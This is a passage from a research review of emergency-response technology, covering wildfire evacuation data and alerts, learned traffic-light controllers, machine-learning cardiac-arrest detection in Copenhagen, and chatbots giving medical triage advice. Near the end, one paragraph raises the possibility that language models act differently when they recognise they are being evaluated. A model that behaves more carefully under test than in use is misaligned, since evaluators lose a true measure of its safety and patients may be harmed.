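*Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data* measured departures in both of that week's large fires by comparing the number of Facebook users in squares about 2.4 km wide with the average for the same squares over 45 days before the fires. In the evacuation zones, the number of users was at most about 60% below normal in the Palisades fire and about 40% in the Eaton fire. The decrease in individual squares ranged from zero to 95% and was generally larger nearer the fire.

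The study calls this decrease a compliance rate, but it measures only how many fewer people were in a square. A person who fled before any order counts as having complied, and someone who arrives to help cancels out someone who leaves. A square can also include streets that were not under an order. So the 40% figure doesn't mean that 60% of residents ignored instructions, but it is a good reason for a simulation not to assume that everyone in a zone leaves.

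The study's departure curves show less about when people left than they seem to. The study defines them as running totals of the users missing in each eight-hour window, so someone who leaves and stays away is counted again in every later window. If everyone had left in the first window and stayed away for the full three days, the curve would have reached only 33% after 24 hours. The study's figure of about 40% at that point is therefore compatible with most evacuees having left early.

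The clearest contrast is between two parts of Altadena, the community that the Eaton fire hit hardest. According to the study's timeline, the area east of Lake Avenue got an evacuation order at 8 p.m. on January 7, while the area to the west got its first at 3:25 a.m. on January 8. People in the east left soon after the order, and departures in the west rose later, peaking between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. This fits the idea that many people wait for an order. But the western order came in the middle of one of the eight-hour windows in the data, so the data can't show exactly who left before it, and some people may have left because they saw flames.

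Evacuation simulations also require data on where people go. The study estimates that about three-quarters of evacuation trips in each fire ended in residential areas and only about 3% at hotels, based on the mix of land uses in each destination square. Because much of Los Angeles is residential, this method would classify many trips as residential even if evacuees often slept elsewhere. The study acknowledges that it underestimates hotel stays.

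### Reviews of the evacuation orders

Los Angeles County hired the consultancy McChrystal Group to review how it had warned and evacuated people. *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) found no single point of failure. It described unclear and contradictory policies on who could decide on warnings and orders, large gaps in public understanding of evacuation zones, and inconsistent access to technology among agencies working in the same command. Wind had also grounded the aircraft that might have shown where the Eaton fire was heading.

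The delay in west Altadena remains in dispute. PBS SoCal's *After-action report finds outdated, unclear and contradictory alerts hampered Eaton Fire evacuations* reports that just before midnight, hours before the alerts went out, firefighters in the field suggested evacuating the area. A later investigation found text messages that field staff sent to the commanders at 11:30 and 11:32 p.m., and McChrystal Group's *Amendment to After-Action Review of Alert Notification Systems and Evacuation Policies* (2026) added them to the record.

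That investigation was Citygate Associates' *Investigation Report of the Eaton Fire Evacuation Alerts* (2026). LAist reports that it found "no failure" by emergency officials to issue timely orders west of Lake Avenue, where all but one of the fire's 19 deaths occurred. The county fire department commissioned the investigation, which examined the department's own decisions. When Los Angeles County published its *Eaton & Palisades Fires After-Action Reviews and Reports*, the state auditor was still reviewing the fires and the attorney general had opened an investigation.

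Officials may have made reasonable decisions with the information they had, but no route planner can help a resident who is asleep and has not been told to leave. A simulation would have to treat the timing of the evacuation order as uncertain, just like the number of cars. In the Palisades, it would need to allow for people leaving before the order, and in Altadena, for a very late order.

### The alert that went to ten million people

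On January 9, the county tried to warn residents near the Kenneth fire to prepare to leave, but the message went to phones across the whole county, which has about 10 million people. Ordinary alerting software, not AI, caused the error, and the operators' wording made it worse.

*Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) reports that the outline of the alert's target area did not reach the federal system that sends alerts to phones. Operators select the area on a map, and software from the company Genasys passes the outline to that system. The software gave the operators no warning that the outline was missing. Staff had selected the correct area (Insurance Journal, 2025). They cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a corrected message 20 minutes later. But the original wording was vague and did not name a place,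 so people far from the fire could not tell that the alert wasn't meant for them.

Genasys believes that a network disruption caused the error, but Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that the company could not reproduce the error. Garcia's report had suggested that McChrystal Group might look into Genasys's explanation. The consultancy did not examine the incident, according to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, so the explanation is still the vendor's own account.

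The county had recently switched to this alerting software. Firehouse's *Did L.A. County's New Emergency Alert System Hurt Response?* describes its first real-world test on December 9, 2024, when the county sent several evacuation orders for the Franklin fire in Malibu. A month later, the county had to send dozens of alerts for several fires, and the vast majority went out as planned. The December test showed that the software worked, but not how it would behave if an outline went missing. The software now warns operators when an alert is about to go to the entire county, which would have addressed the problem whatever the cause.

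Genasys objected that the investigation had ignored how much its software sped up evacuation notices. The county's account partly supports this. Before the county had standard zones, staff drew each area by hand and moved files between several systems, which was slow and prone to error.

### Traffic lights that learn in simulation

Some researchers want to run traffic lights with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. In training, a controller tries many actions in a simulator and learns to repeat those that earn a reward, in this case for shorter queues. *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* tested such controllers at one simulated intersection when traffic changed. A controller trained for one traffic pattern and used unchanged on others had travel times 7% to 66% longer than the best alternative in four of five scenarios.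 In the worst case, where total traffic was raised by 30%, travel time averaged 245 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for a controller trained for that traffic.

The study mainly examined MetaLight, a method that trains a controller on many traffic patterns so it can adjust to a new one with little data. Its travel times were 4% to 22% longer than the best result in each scenario. MetaLight performed well when total traffic increased and worst when traffic shifted between directions.

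An evacuation would probably shift traffic far more than these tests did. The researchers measured each shift as

$$D=\sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where $p_i$ is the share of vehicles making movement $i$, such as a left turn from the north, in training and $q_i$ is the share in the test. In the scenario where MetaLight did worst, $D$ was 0.209. Suppose an intersection has only two movements, with half the vehicles making each in training, and that an evacuation puts 98% of them on one. Then $D$ is about 1.27. If police close the other direction completely, $q_i$ becomes zero and $D$ is infinite, which says little about how hard the remaining traffic is to control.

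MetaLight adjusted in about two minutes, while training a new controller took about two hours. In the Palisades, gridlock began about an hour and a half after the fire was first reported, so only MetaLight would have been fast enough to help. It would still have needed data from an evacuation that had just begun. The test also leaves out abandoned cars, which are a common problem in evacuations and make a green light useless when they block the road beyond it.

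### Crisis alerts and closures in navigation apps since 2017

Waze has since added a feature for evacuation zones. If an agency supplies a zone's outline in advance, the app avoids routing drivers through the zone during a crisis, even if the detour takes longer. This changes the app's objective, which corrects the fault in the empty-road example. But Waze warns that if it receives the outline during an emergency, the app may still route people through the zone until the map has fully updated.

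Waze's help page lists the advance-outline pilot as live only in New York City, Florida, South Carolina, Georgia and Virginia Beach. Los Angeles County seems well suited to it because it had already drawn standard evacuation zones. Agencies have to email Waze to activate a zone, which gives staff another task during the emergency.

Google Maps shows an alert when a driver picks a route into an area affected by a crisis, and lets users report closed roads. It tracks fires from satellite images using a machine learning model. Google cautions that a fire's real outline may differ by several miles from the one on the map. The map is accurate enough to tell someone about a fire in the region, but not to help a driver choose between two parallel streets.

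Waze's *Building Resilient Communities* reports that during the 2025 fires the company provided closures for about 5,000 road segments, which affected 177,500 drives, and that 17,100 drivers viewed its 195 evacuation zones. The number of closures is more than ten times the 443 in December 2017, though the 2025 fires also destroyed far more buildings. These figures measure reach, but they don't show how quickly each closure appeared, how many routes still led into danger or whether anyone got out sooner. There seems to be no independent evaluation of these questions.

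Better closure data would have helped only a little in the Palisades, because drivers had few ways out and traffic on the Pacific Coast Highway had slowed to 12 miles per hour by 1 p.m. INRIX reports that the county now sends evacuation warnings to the zones next to those under an order, to give residents more time and spread out the traffic. This may work if the neighbours leave early, but if they wait until they see smoke, the warnings could add their cars to the same queue.

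## Cardiac-arrest detection in Copenhagen's emergency calls

A person in cardiac arrest needs chest compressions within minutes, often before an ambulance can arrive. An emergency dispatcher can explain to a caller how to give them, but first has to recognise the arrest from what the caller says. In Copenhagen, a machine-learning model detected more arrests than the dispatchers did, and it was about as accurate on live calls as it had been in testing. But in a randomised trial, dispatchers did not recognise significantly more arrests when they were shown the model's alerts.

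### How the software turned a call into an alert

Copenhagen's ambulance service worked on the model with Corti, a Danish start-up. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* explains that one program turned the audio into text and a classifier used that text to predict whether the patient was in cardiac arrest. During a live call, the software recalculated the probability every second from everything said so far. Once the probability passed a preset threshold, a prominent alert could appear on the dispatcher's main screen.

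Cardiac arrests are hard to recognise by phone because they make up only about 1% of emergency calls, and a patient in arrest may still gasp, which can sound like breathing. Den Præhospitale Virksomhed's *Kunstig intelligens, stemmegenkelse og perspektiver i sundhedsvæsenet* (2017), a promotional slide deck from the ambulance service, gives an example. A relative first says the man is breathing, but sounds unsure. At 1 minute 13 seconds, the relative adds that he is gasping and that it sounds like snoring. Two seconds later, an alert puts the probability of cardiac arrest above 90% and suggests chest compressions.

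### Accuracy on recorded and live calls

Blomberg, Folke and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest*, tested the model on 108,607 calls from 2014. They used cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a model on some of the calls and tests it on the rest. The model recognised 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers who took the calls had recognised 72.5%. It recognised 117 arrests that the dispatchers missed, compared with 10 for which the reverse was true. Its median time to recognition was 44 seconds, against 54 for the dispatchers. However, the 84.1% came from a single prediction at the end of each recording, and a live alert has to come while the caller is still on the line.

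The same model then ran on live calls from September 2018 to December 2019 in a trial (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021, *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*).

| | Recorded calls, 2014 | Live calls, 2018–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls processed | 108,607 | 169,049 |
| Cardiac arrests | 918 (0.8%) | 1,110 (0.7%) |
| Model's sensitivity | 84.1% | 85.0% |
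| Dispatchers' sensitivity | 72.5% | 77.5% |
| Model's specificity | 97.3% | 97.4% |
| Dispatchers' specificity | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Model's positive predictive value | 20.9% | 17.8% |

The model's sensitivity and specificity barely changed on the live calls. Its positive predictive value fell, but arrests were slightly rarer among those calls, which is enough to explain the drop. The stable specificity is a good result, because checking the threshold every second gives a call without an arrest many chances to trigger a false alert. Conditions were favourable, though, because the live calls came to the same ambulance service in the same city and the trial ended just before the COVID-19 pandemic.

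In *When the machine is wrong*, Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues (2023) examined the model's errors on the live calls. In 31% of the arrests it missed, the caller described a completely different condition, and in 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally. Language barriers affected 23% of the missed arrests. In 28% of the false alerts, the caller described the patient as unconscious, and in 13% the patient had clearly been dead too long to revive.

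### Who was in the trial

The trial tested whether seeing the alerts helped dispatchers. Most of the dispatchers were nurses, and the rest were paramedics. The model flagged 5,847 calls, of which 5,242 were eligible. A random number generator assigned each eligible call to one of two groups. Dispatchers saw the alert in 2,581 calls, while the software recorded it without showing it in the other 2,661.

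Dispatchers could ignore an alert. If they accepted it, their instructions were to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately.

The researchers then excluded 4,588 of the randomised calls, or 88%. Of these, 4,283 were false alerts, for which the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry had no confirmed arrest. The other 305 included repeat calls about the same patient, calls from the police and calls where somebody had already started cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR). This left 654 confirmed arrests.

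Leaving out the false alerts makes sense for measuring recognition, since a dispatcher can't recognise an arrest that didn't happen. But the main comparison therefore doesn't measure the downsides of false alerts.

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognised by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
| Missed by the dispatcher | 22 | 32 |
| Average time to recognition | about 1.7 minutes | 1.7 minutes |
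| Dispatcher began CPR instructions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

Recognition differed by 2.6 percentage points (P = .15). If the alerts had no effect, a difference at least this large would appear about 15% of the time. The counts are compatible with effects ranging from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 7, so the trial doesn't rule out a modest benefit. Dispatchers were no faster with the alerts, and the small difference in CPR instructions could easily be due to chance.

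### Why the alerts changed so little

Dispatchers seem mostly to have continued the call as they would have without an alert. They recognised an arrest about 20 seconds after an alert appeared. When the alert was hidden, they recognised the arrest about 22 seconds after it would have appeared. If they had accepted every alert at once, they would have recognised arrests about 20 seconds sooner. The software gave no reasons for its predictions, so a dispatcher who disagreed with one could check it only against the call itself.

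Blomberg and colleagues attributed the result to dispatchers not following the alerts. That is part of the explanation, but the alerts also had little room to improve recognition. The trial included only arrests that the model had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of these without seeing an alert, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference, based on the gap between the model and the dispatchers in the 2014 recordings, but even perfect recognition would have added only 9.5 points.

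False alerts gave dispatchers a reason for caution. The model's positive predictive value was 17.8%, so dispatchers saw between four and five false alerts for each correct one. Alerts that identified an arrest the dispatcher would otherwise have missed were rarer still, because many of the correct ones concerned arrests the dispatcher would have recognised anyway.

According to the published counts, dispatchers across both groups missed 54 arrests that the model had flagged, and sent less than a full cardiac-arrest response to 1,519 of the calls with false alerts. If these were the calls on which dispatchers disagreed with the model, the model was right in only roughly 3% of them. A dispatcher who trusted their own judgement over an alert was therefore usually correct, although the few mistakes could be fatal.

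### What following every alert would have cost

Dispatchers missed 54 arrests, 22 in the group with alerts and 32 in the group without. The model had flagged every call in the comparison, so following every alert in both groups would have caught all 54. But dispatchers saw a correct alert and still did not recognise the arrest in only 22 cases. The trial had hidden the alert from them in the other 32.

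Blomberg's team estimated that full compliance would have increased ambulance dispatches by 2.7%, from 56,449 to 57,968. That is 1,519 more over 16 months, about three a day, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. This increase seems reasonable when ambulances are available, because early CPR improves the chance of survival. It would be much harder to justify when every ambulance is busy, since an unnecessary dispatch could delay help for someone else. The 2.7% also excludes physician-staffed vehicles, which are probably scarcer.

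The benefit is also uncertain, because dispatchers who recognise an arrest do not always begin CPR instructions. They recognised more than nine-tenths of the confirmed arrests but began instructions in fewer than two-thirds of them. Some of the 54 patients might not have received CPR even if the dispatcher had accepted the alert.

### A quarter of calls went unprocessed

The software processed only 169,049 of the 226,130 emergency calls Copenhagen received during the trial. The servers were too small for the workload, and the resulting downtime kept the software from processing about 25% of the calls. The test on the 2014 recordings could not have shown this problem, because the software could process recordings whenever a server was free.

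The downtime affected calls with and without arrests equally, so it should not have biased the comparison between the two groups. But it greatly affects how useful the whole system is. A model that detects 85.0% of arrests but runs on only three-quarters of calls detects about 64% of all arrests. Dispatchers recognised 77.5%, even though the model was more sensitive than they were when it was running.

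### What the trial leaves open

The trial cannot show how the system would perform in a mass emergency, when heavy demand could affect both the dispatchers and the software. *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, a Norwegian interview study, found that dispatchers under a high workload felt they had to keep calls short, gathered less information and had less opportunity to ask colleagues for advice. Shorter calls would also give a speech model fewer words to work with, and a surge in calls could overload servers that were already too small. Busy dispatchers might rely more on the alerts, or might have even less time to deal with false ones.

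The trial also cannot show whether training would have changed the result. Blomberg and colleagues wrote that in hindsight they should have given dispatchers more education about the model. This is plausible, but all the dispatchers worked under the same protocol, so there was no better-trained group for comparison. Training people to follow every alert would also lead to more unnecessary dispatches, unless the model gave fewer false alerts.

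Dispatchers handled calls with and without visible alerts, so the alerts could have taught them to recognise arrests better without them. This would have made the alerts' benefit look smaller than it was. The trial did not compare survival between the groups. A service with another language or other call procedures would need its own test.

### Deployment and newer models

Copenhagen adopted the system despite the trial's result. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), a catalogue of AI projects from Region Hovedstaden, the Danish capital region, describes it as permanent decision support. The entry's heading translates as "Artificial intelligence saves more lives". The ambulance service's director said the system made it possible to recognise 10% more arrests. That figure is close to the model's advantage over dispatchers on recorded calls, but the trial did not show that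 dispatchers achieved this gain.

Few researchers have since tested whether such tools change dispatchers' decisions. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Only two were randomised trials, the Copenhagen one and a later one from Sweden. Eleven studies developed new models, all without external validation. The review also covers a Swedish evaluation of a model that detected 86% of cardiac arrests, with a median time of 72 seconds compared with 94 for dispatchers. Its results resemble Copenhagen's accuracy results, but it was also retrospective.

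A newer model for stroke is at the same early stage. *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combined call transcripts with medical records from Bergen in Norway. In cross-validation, the model had a sensitivity of 81.0% and a specificity of 79.6%, and it identified nine of 14 strokes that dispatchers had missed. But 684 of the 2,980 patients (23%) had a stroke, a far higher share than in ordinary calls. These figures imply that about 54% of the model's alerts in the test were correct. If strokes made up 1% of calls, that would fall to about 4%, a much worse ratio of false to correct alerts than the Copenhagen dispatchers faced. The researchers have not yet adjusted the alert threshold for live use, and they did not test whether the model changes dispatchers' decisions.

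### A Swedish trial in which dispatchers followed the advice

The second randomised trial had a more encouraging result. In *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026) studied situations in which two or more low-priority patients were waiting for the same ambulance. The trial covered 1,245 of these situations in two Swedish regions between 2021 and 2024. When an ambulance became free, the dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button to compare them. In about half of the cases, chosen at random, the software then marked the patient with the highest predicted risk.

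The researchers counted a decision as correct if the ambulance went first to the patient with the worst vital signs, as measured afterwards. Ties also counted as correct.

| How the first patient was chosen | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random (simulated) | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without advice | 62.5% |
| By dispatchers with advice | 68.3% |
| By always following the advice (estimated) | 72.2% |

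Dispatchers sent the ambulance first to the model's top-ranked patient in 80.9% of cases when they saw the advice, compared with 54.0% when they did not. The advice clearly changed what they did, but the evidence that it improved their decisions is weaker. The P value was .047, and Spangler and colleagues acknowledge that using a different random seed to fill in missing vital signs could make the result non-significant. They also stopped the trial before reaching the planned 1,500 situations, and Lee and colleagues rate it as having a high risk of bias.

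The researchers excluded 350 comparisons because no ambulance left before the next comparison, and 200 of these had started in the group without advice. This imbalance is one sign of possible bias. It also suggests that dispatchers wanted the advice, since they may have been repeating the comparison in the hope of seeing the model's choice.

The Swedish advice was probably easier to follow than the Copenhagen alerts. It came when the dispatcher asked for it, and the patients were all getting an ambulance anyway, so following it did not require an extra vehicle. A Copenhagen alert interrupted a conversation and called for a full emergency response. Neither trial directly tested whether these differences mattered. Displaying the Swedish model's confidence did not significantly change how often dispatchers followed its advice.

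The Swedish team also prepared for the possibility that the model would become less accurate. A monitoring committee compared the model's risk scores with patients' later vital signs, and the researchers retrained it early in the trial when its performance seemed to be declining. They found no steady decline over the nearly four years of the study. The trial involved real ambulance shortages, but only among low-priority patients, and dispatchers left out cases where location or conditions at the scene affected the choice. Those factors would probably affect many more decisions in a mass emergency.

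## Language models giving emergency advice

Copenhagen's dispatchers had training, a protocol and a caller they could question. Someone who asks a chatbot about a sudden headache has no dispatcher to help them choose which symptoms to mention, judge the reply and decide whether to call an ambulance. Most tests of language models leave out these steps. When researchers at the University of Oxford included them, people using a language model chose the right level of care no more often than people who mostly used search engines or health websites.

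### The finished case in a medical test

A medical benchmark usually gives the model a complete, orderly case with the patient's age, history and symptoms. A frightened person may instead send half a sentence, leave out the decisive symptom, or mention that a friend thinks it is nothing. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) points out that doctors deal with this by taking a history. It cites an older outpatient study in which the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. A benchmark question that supplies the history therefore often leaves out most of the diagnostic work.

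Even tests written in a patient's voice can be unrealistic. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) used messages with a median length of 564 words, and few people in a crisis would type that much.

### The Oxford experiment

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three randomly assigned groups each used a different 2024 model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website.

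Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. They named the medical conditions they thought were relevant and chose one of five levels of care: self-care, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group. They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

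| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | below 34.5% | below 34.5% | below 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | below 44.2% | below 44.2% | below 44.2% |

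The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the participants with a language model, though this still implies that fewer than half of the control group named one. The four groups did not differ significantly in how accurately they chose a level of care. Overall, participants chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and they tended to underestimate how serious the situation was.

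The drop from about 95% to below 34.5% in naming the disease is the study's best-known result, but in an emergency it matters more whether someone goes to hospital. The models did poorly on that question even alone, averaging 56.3%, and Llama 3's lead over the people using it was not statistically significant. The experiment therefore found that people got less from the models than the models could provide, and that the models assessed urgency poorly even with a complete case.

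The participants were also healthy people paid £2.25 to imagine an illness. Real patients can feel their symptoms and may notice things a written scenario leaves out, but they may be in pain or panicking. It is unclear which effect would be larger.

### Where the right answer got lost

Some participants never gave the models all the necessary information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of it. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Other participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the range of answers they got.

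Even more information was lost after the model replied. A relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations on average but appeared in fewer than 34.5% of final answers, so at most about half of the participants who saw a relevant condition included it in their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so their choices were only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random.

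The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two participants sent a model very similar messages describing the symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second person could not have known that a slightly different message would have produced the opposite advice.

A confident tone is not a reliable sign of accuracy either. Two Oxford participants justified their decisions in human terms, and one said that the AI "seemed pretty confident". In the psychiatric test, the chatbots had to state how confident they were, and they reported high confidence in 95.6% of their ratings, including all 23 that rated an emergency as less urgent than it was.

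The researchers also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault kept the models from replying in time. Replacing them makes sense in a study of advice, but in an emergency those people would have had no answer, much as overloaded servers in Copenhagen never processed some calls.

### Exam questions and simulated patients did not predict the failures

Bean and colleagues checked whether simpler tests would have revealed the problem. They first scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios. In several cases, a model correctly answered more than 80% of the questions matched to a scenario, but fewer than 20% of the people using it succeeded in that scenario.

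The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient with no medical knowledge, and ran 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. Their results also varied too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or none did.

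The simulation scored too high, and it was also only weakly useful for showing which scenarios people find difficult. When simulated patients did 30 percentage points better on one scenario than on another, real people did only about 6 to 10 points better at choosing a level of care. For naming conditions, the simulated scores were unrelated to the real ones. The simulated patient communicated much better than a person, possibly because it had the complete scenario in front of it and no reason to forget or misunderstand any of it.

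### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it without human users in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios and had the chatbot choose one of four levels of urgency, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department now. They presented each scenario with and without findings such as laboratory results, and varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family played the symptoms down, which produced 960 responses.

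ChatGPT Health rated 33 of 64 emergency responses (52%) as less urgent than they were, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses covered only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate check on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta, the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. The 52% therefore mostly reflects a problem with asthma, whose danger depends on how it is developing, and is not an estimate of how many emergencies the chatbot misses in general.

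In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of responses with a changed urgency recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all of the changed recommendations were still medically acceptable.

The results for suicidal patients are harder to excuse. ChatGPT Health can display a banner with a link to a crisis line. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history. It appeared in none when the researchers added normal laboratory results, even though such results do not make a suicidal person safer.

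Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson said the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health, which is designed for follow-up questions. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes the company saying that the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment". The point about follow-up questions is fair, but the disclaimer is a weaker defence because people will ask about emergencies whatever the product is for.

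### How the answer format changed the result

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) examined how much the test's design contributed to the 52%. The original prompt told the chatbot to answer with a letter, use only the information in the message and ask no questions. The researchers gave the basic versions of the same cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and varied the wording and the answer format. The table covers the four emergency cases behind the 52%.

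| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies rated too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, with the original instructions | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One letter | 20.8% |

For the rewritten cases, the error rate more than doubled when the models answered in prose, which two language models acting as judges converted into letters. Every prose answer that the judging models scored as too low in urgency still told the patient to see someone soon, typically that day. For ketoacidosis without laboratory results, the models usually advised checking glucose and ketones now, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not check. The judging models scored this advice as a visit within 24 to 48 hours.

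An earlier experiment by the same team suggested the opposite. On one asthma case, three models each recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but chose the matching letter in no more than six of 25 multiple-choice answers. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects the models' poor performance, but withdrew that general claim after the larger test.

The format affects the score, so neither 17% nor 50% reliably measures how many emergencies these models would miss. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, and their results do not explain the missing crisis banners. They also acknowledge that a model may give different advice when it has to choose a letter, so the change in scores isn't due only to how the answers were marked.

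About 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital depend on something the model did not know, such as a glucose reading, and 37% included a question for the patient. This is some evidence against *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026), which argues that training teaches models to continue the text they have without accounting for missing information. But advice that depends on a glucose reading works only if the patient has a meter, understands the instruction and acts on the reading. In a small sample, a doctor rated 20 of 23 answers as safe. The Oxford participants often failed to use a correct suggestion, which is a reason to test such answers on patients as well.

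Models may also behave differently in testing because they recognise the test. Fraile Navarro and colleagues cite earlier research showing that language models can change their behaviour when they detect an evaluation. A prompt that demands a letter from A to D looks much more like an exam question than a message from a worried patient, so a model that is more careful in exams could appear safer than it is. None of these studies measured this effect, so it remains a possible source of error.

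### Newer models and the alternative of no advice

The models in the Oxford study are now two years old, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using them would benefit.

Newer models tested alone have had mixed results. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* gave three of them questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each model, ChatGPT-5.5 rated the urgency too low in 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models from 2025 or earlier on 45 cases and found no overall improvement in the newer ones. The best model was right 78% of the time. That result is weak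 evidence about the models of late 2026, but it is a reason not to assume that each new release judges urgency better.

Better design may help people as much as a more capable model. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports a trial offered to 5,960 US adults in the Google Health App. The trial compared a chatbot with minimal instructions to two agents built to prepare people for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. Preparing for an appointment is much easier than deciding whether to call an ambulance, and people who feel prepared may still make the wrong choice. However, an agent that asks for missing symptoms in a fixed order would address one of the main failures in the Oxford study.

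The Oxford study did not compare chatbots with no advice at all, which defenders of chatbots can also argue is the fair comparison. Its control group had the internet, so its results suggest that someone who can use the NHS website would have gained nothing from a 2024 chatbot. They don't show whether a chatbot helps someone who can't find or understand such a site. In a suspected emergency, though, most people in the UK or the US can phone a trained call-taker. A chatbot that delays that call could do harm even if its advice is better than nothing.

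### California's wildfire chatbot

There is less evidence on public agencies' chatbots, and one of the clearest public accounts comes from journalists.

In May 2025, California launched Ask CAL FIRE, a chatbot on the state fire agency's website. The Governor's Office promised quick, reliable answers and near-real-time emergency information (*California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages*, 2025). The news organisation CalMatters, which counts the chatbot among the state's generative AI tools, tried it over the next few weeks. The Markup (2025) also published the CalMatters investigation.

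The chatbot answered correctly when asked which fires were active, but it could not give information about evacuation orders and only sometimes identified law enforcement as issuing them. It listed emergency supplies when asked about an "evacuation kit", but not when the reporters called it a "go bag", a "wildfire ready kit" or a "fire preparedness kit". It used a six-day-old update to report that the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was 50% contained, when the figure had risen to 85%.

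CalMatters asked the chatbot too few questions to calculate an error rate, and found no made-up facts in its answers. In this example, the old figure made the fire look worse than it was, but the same delay could make a growing fire look safer than it is.

Issac Sanchez, CAL FIRE's deputy chief of communications, said that he and a team of about four people had tested the chatbot with questions they expected from the public. This was a sensible start, but staff are likely to phrase questions in the agency's terms, which residents may not use. Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect answers about evacuations. After the launch, the agency was using residents' questions to improve the chatbot, so the public was in effect doing the testing that had been missing.

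*Cal Fire's 'innovation theater' creates a chatbot safety risk*, an opinion piece from the think tank R Street Institute, argues that CAL FIRE should instead have shown containment figures and evacuation orders directly from official databases and published approved answers to common questions. This seems right for facts with one current value, because rephrasing them could introduce errors. A chatbot could still direct people to the right page in their own language.

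### Training call-takers in Nashville

Mistakes do less harm when a language model plays the caller for a trainee. *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI* (Chen and Ma, 2026) describes such a system at Nashville's emergency communications department. Language models played callers over ordinary telephone equipment, and the software then assessed how well the trainee had followed the department's protocol. The system had no access to live emergency calls. Over six months, 190 users completed 1,120 training sessions.

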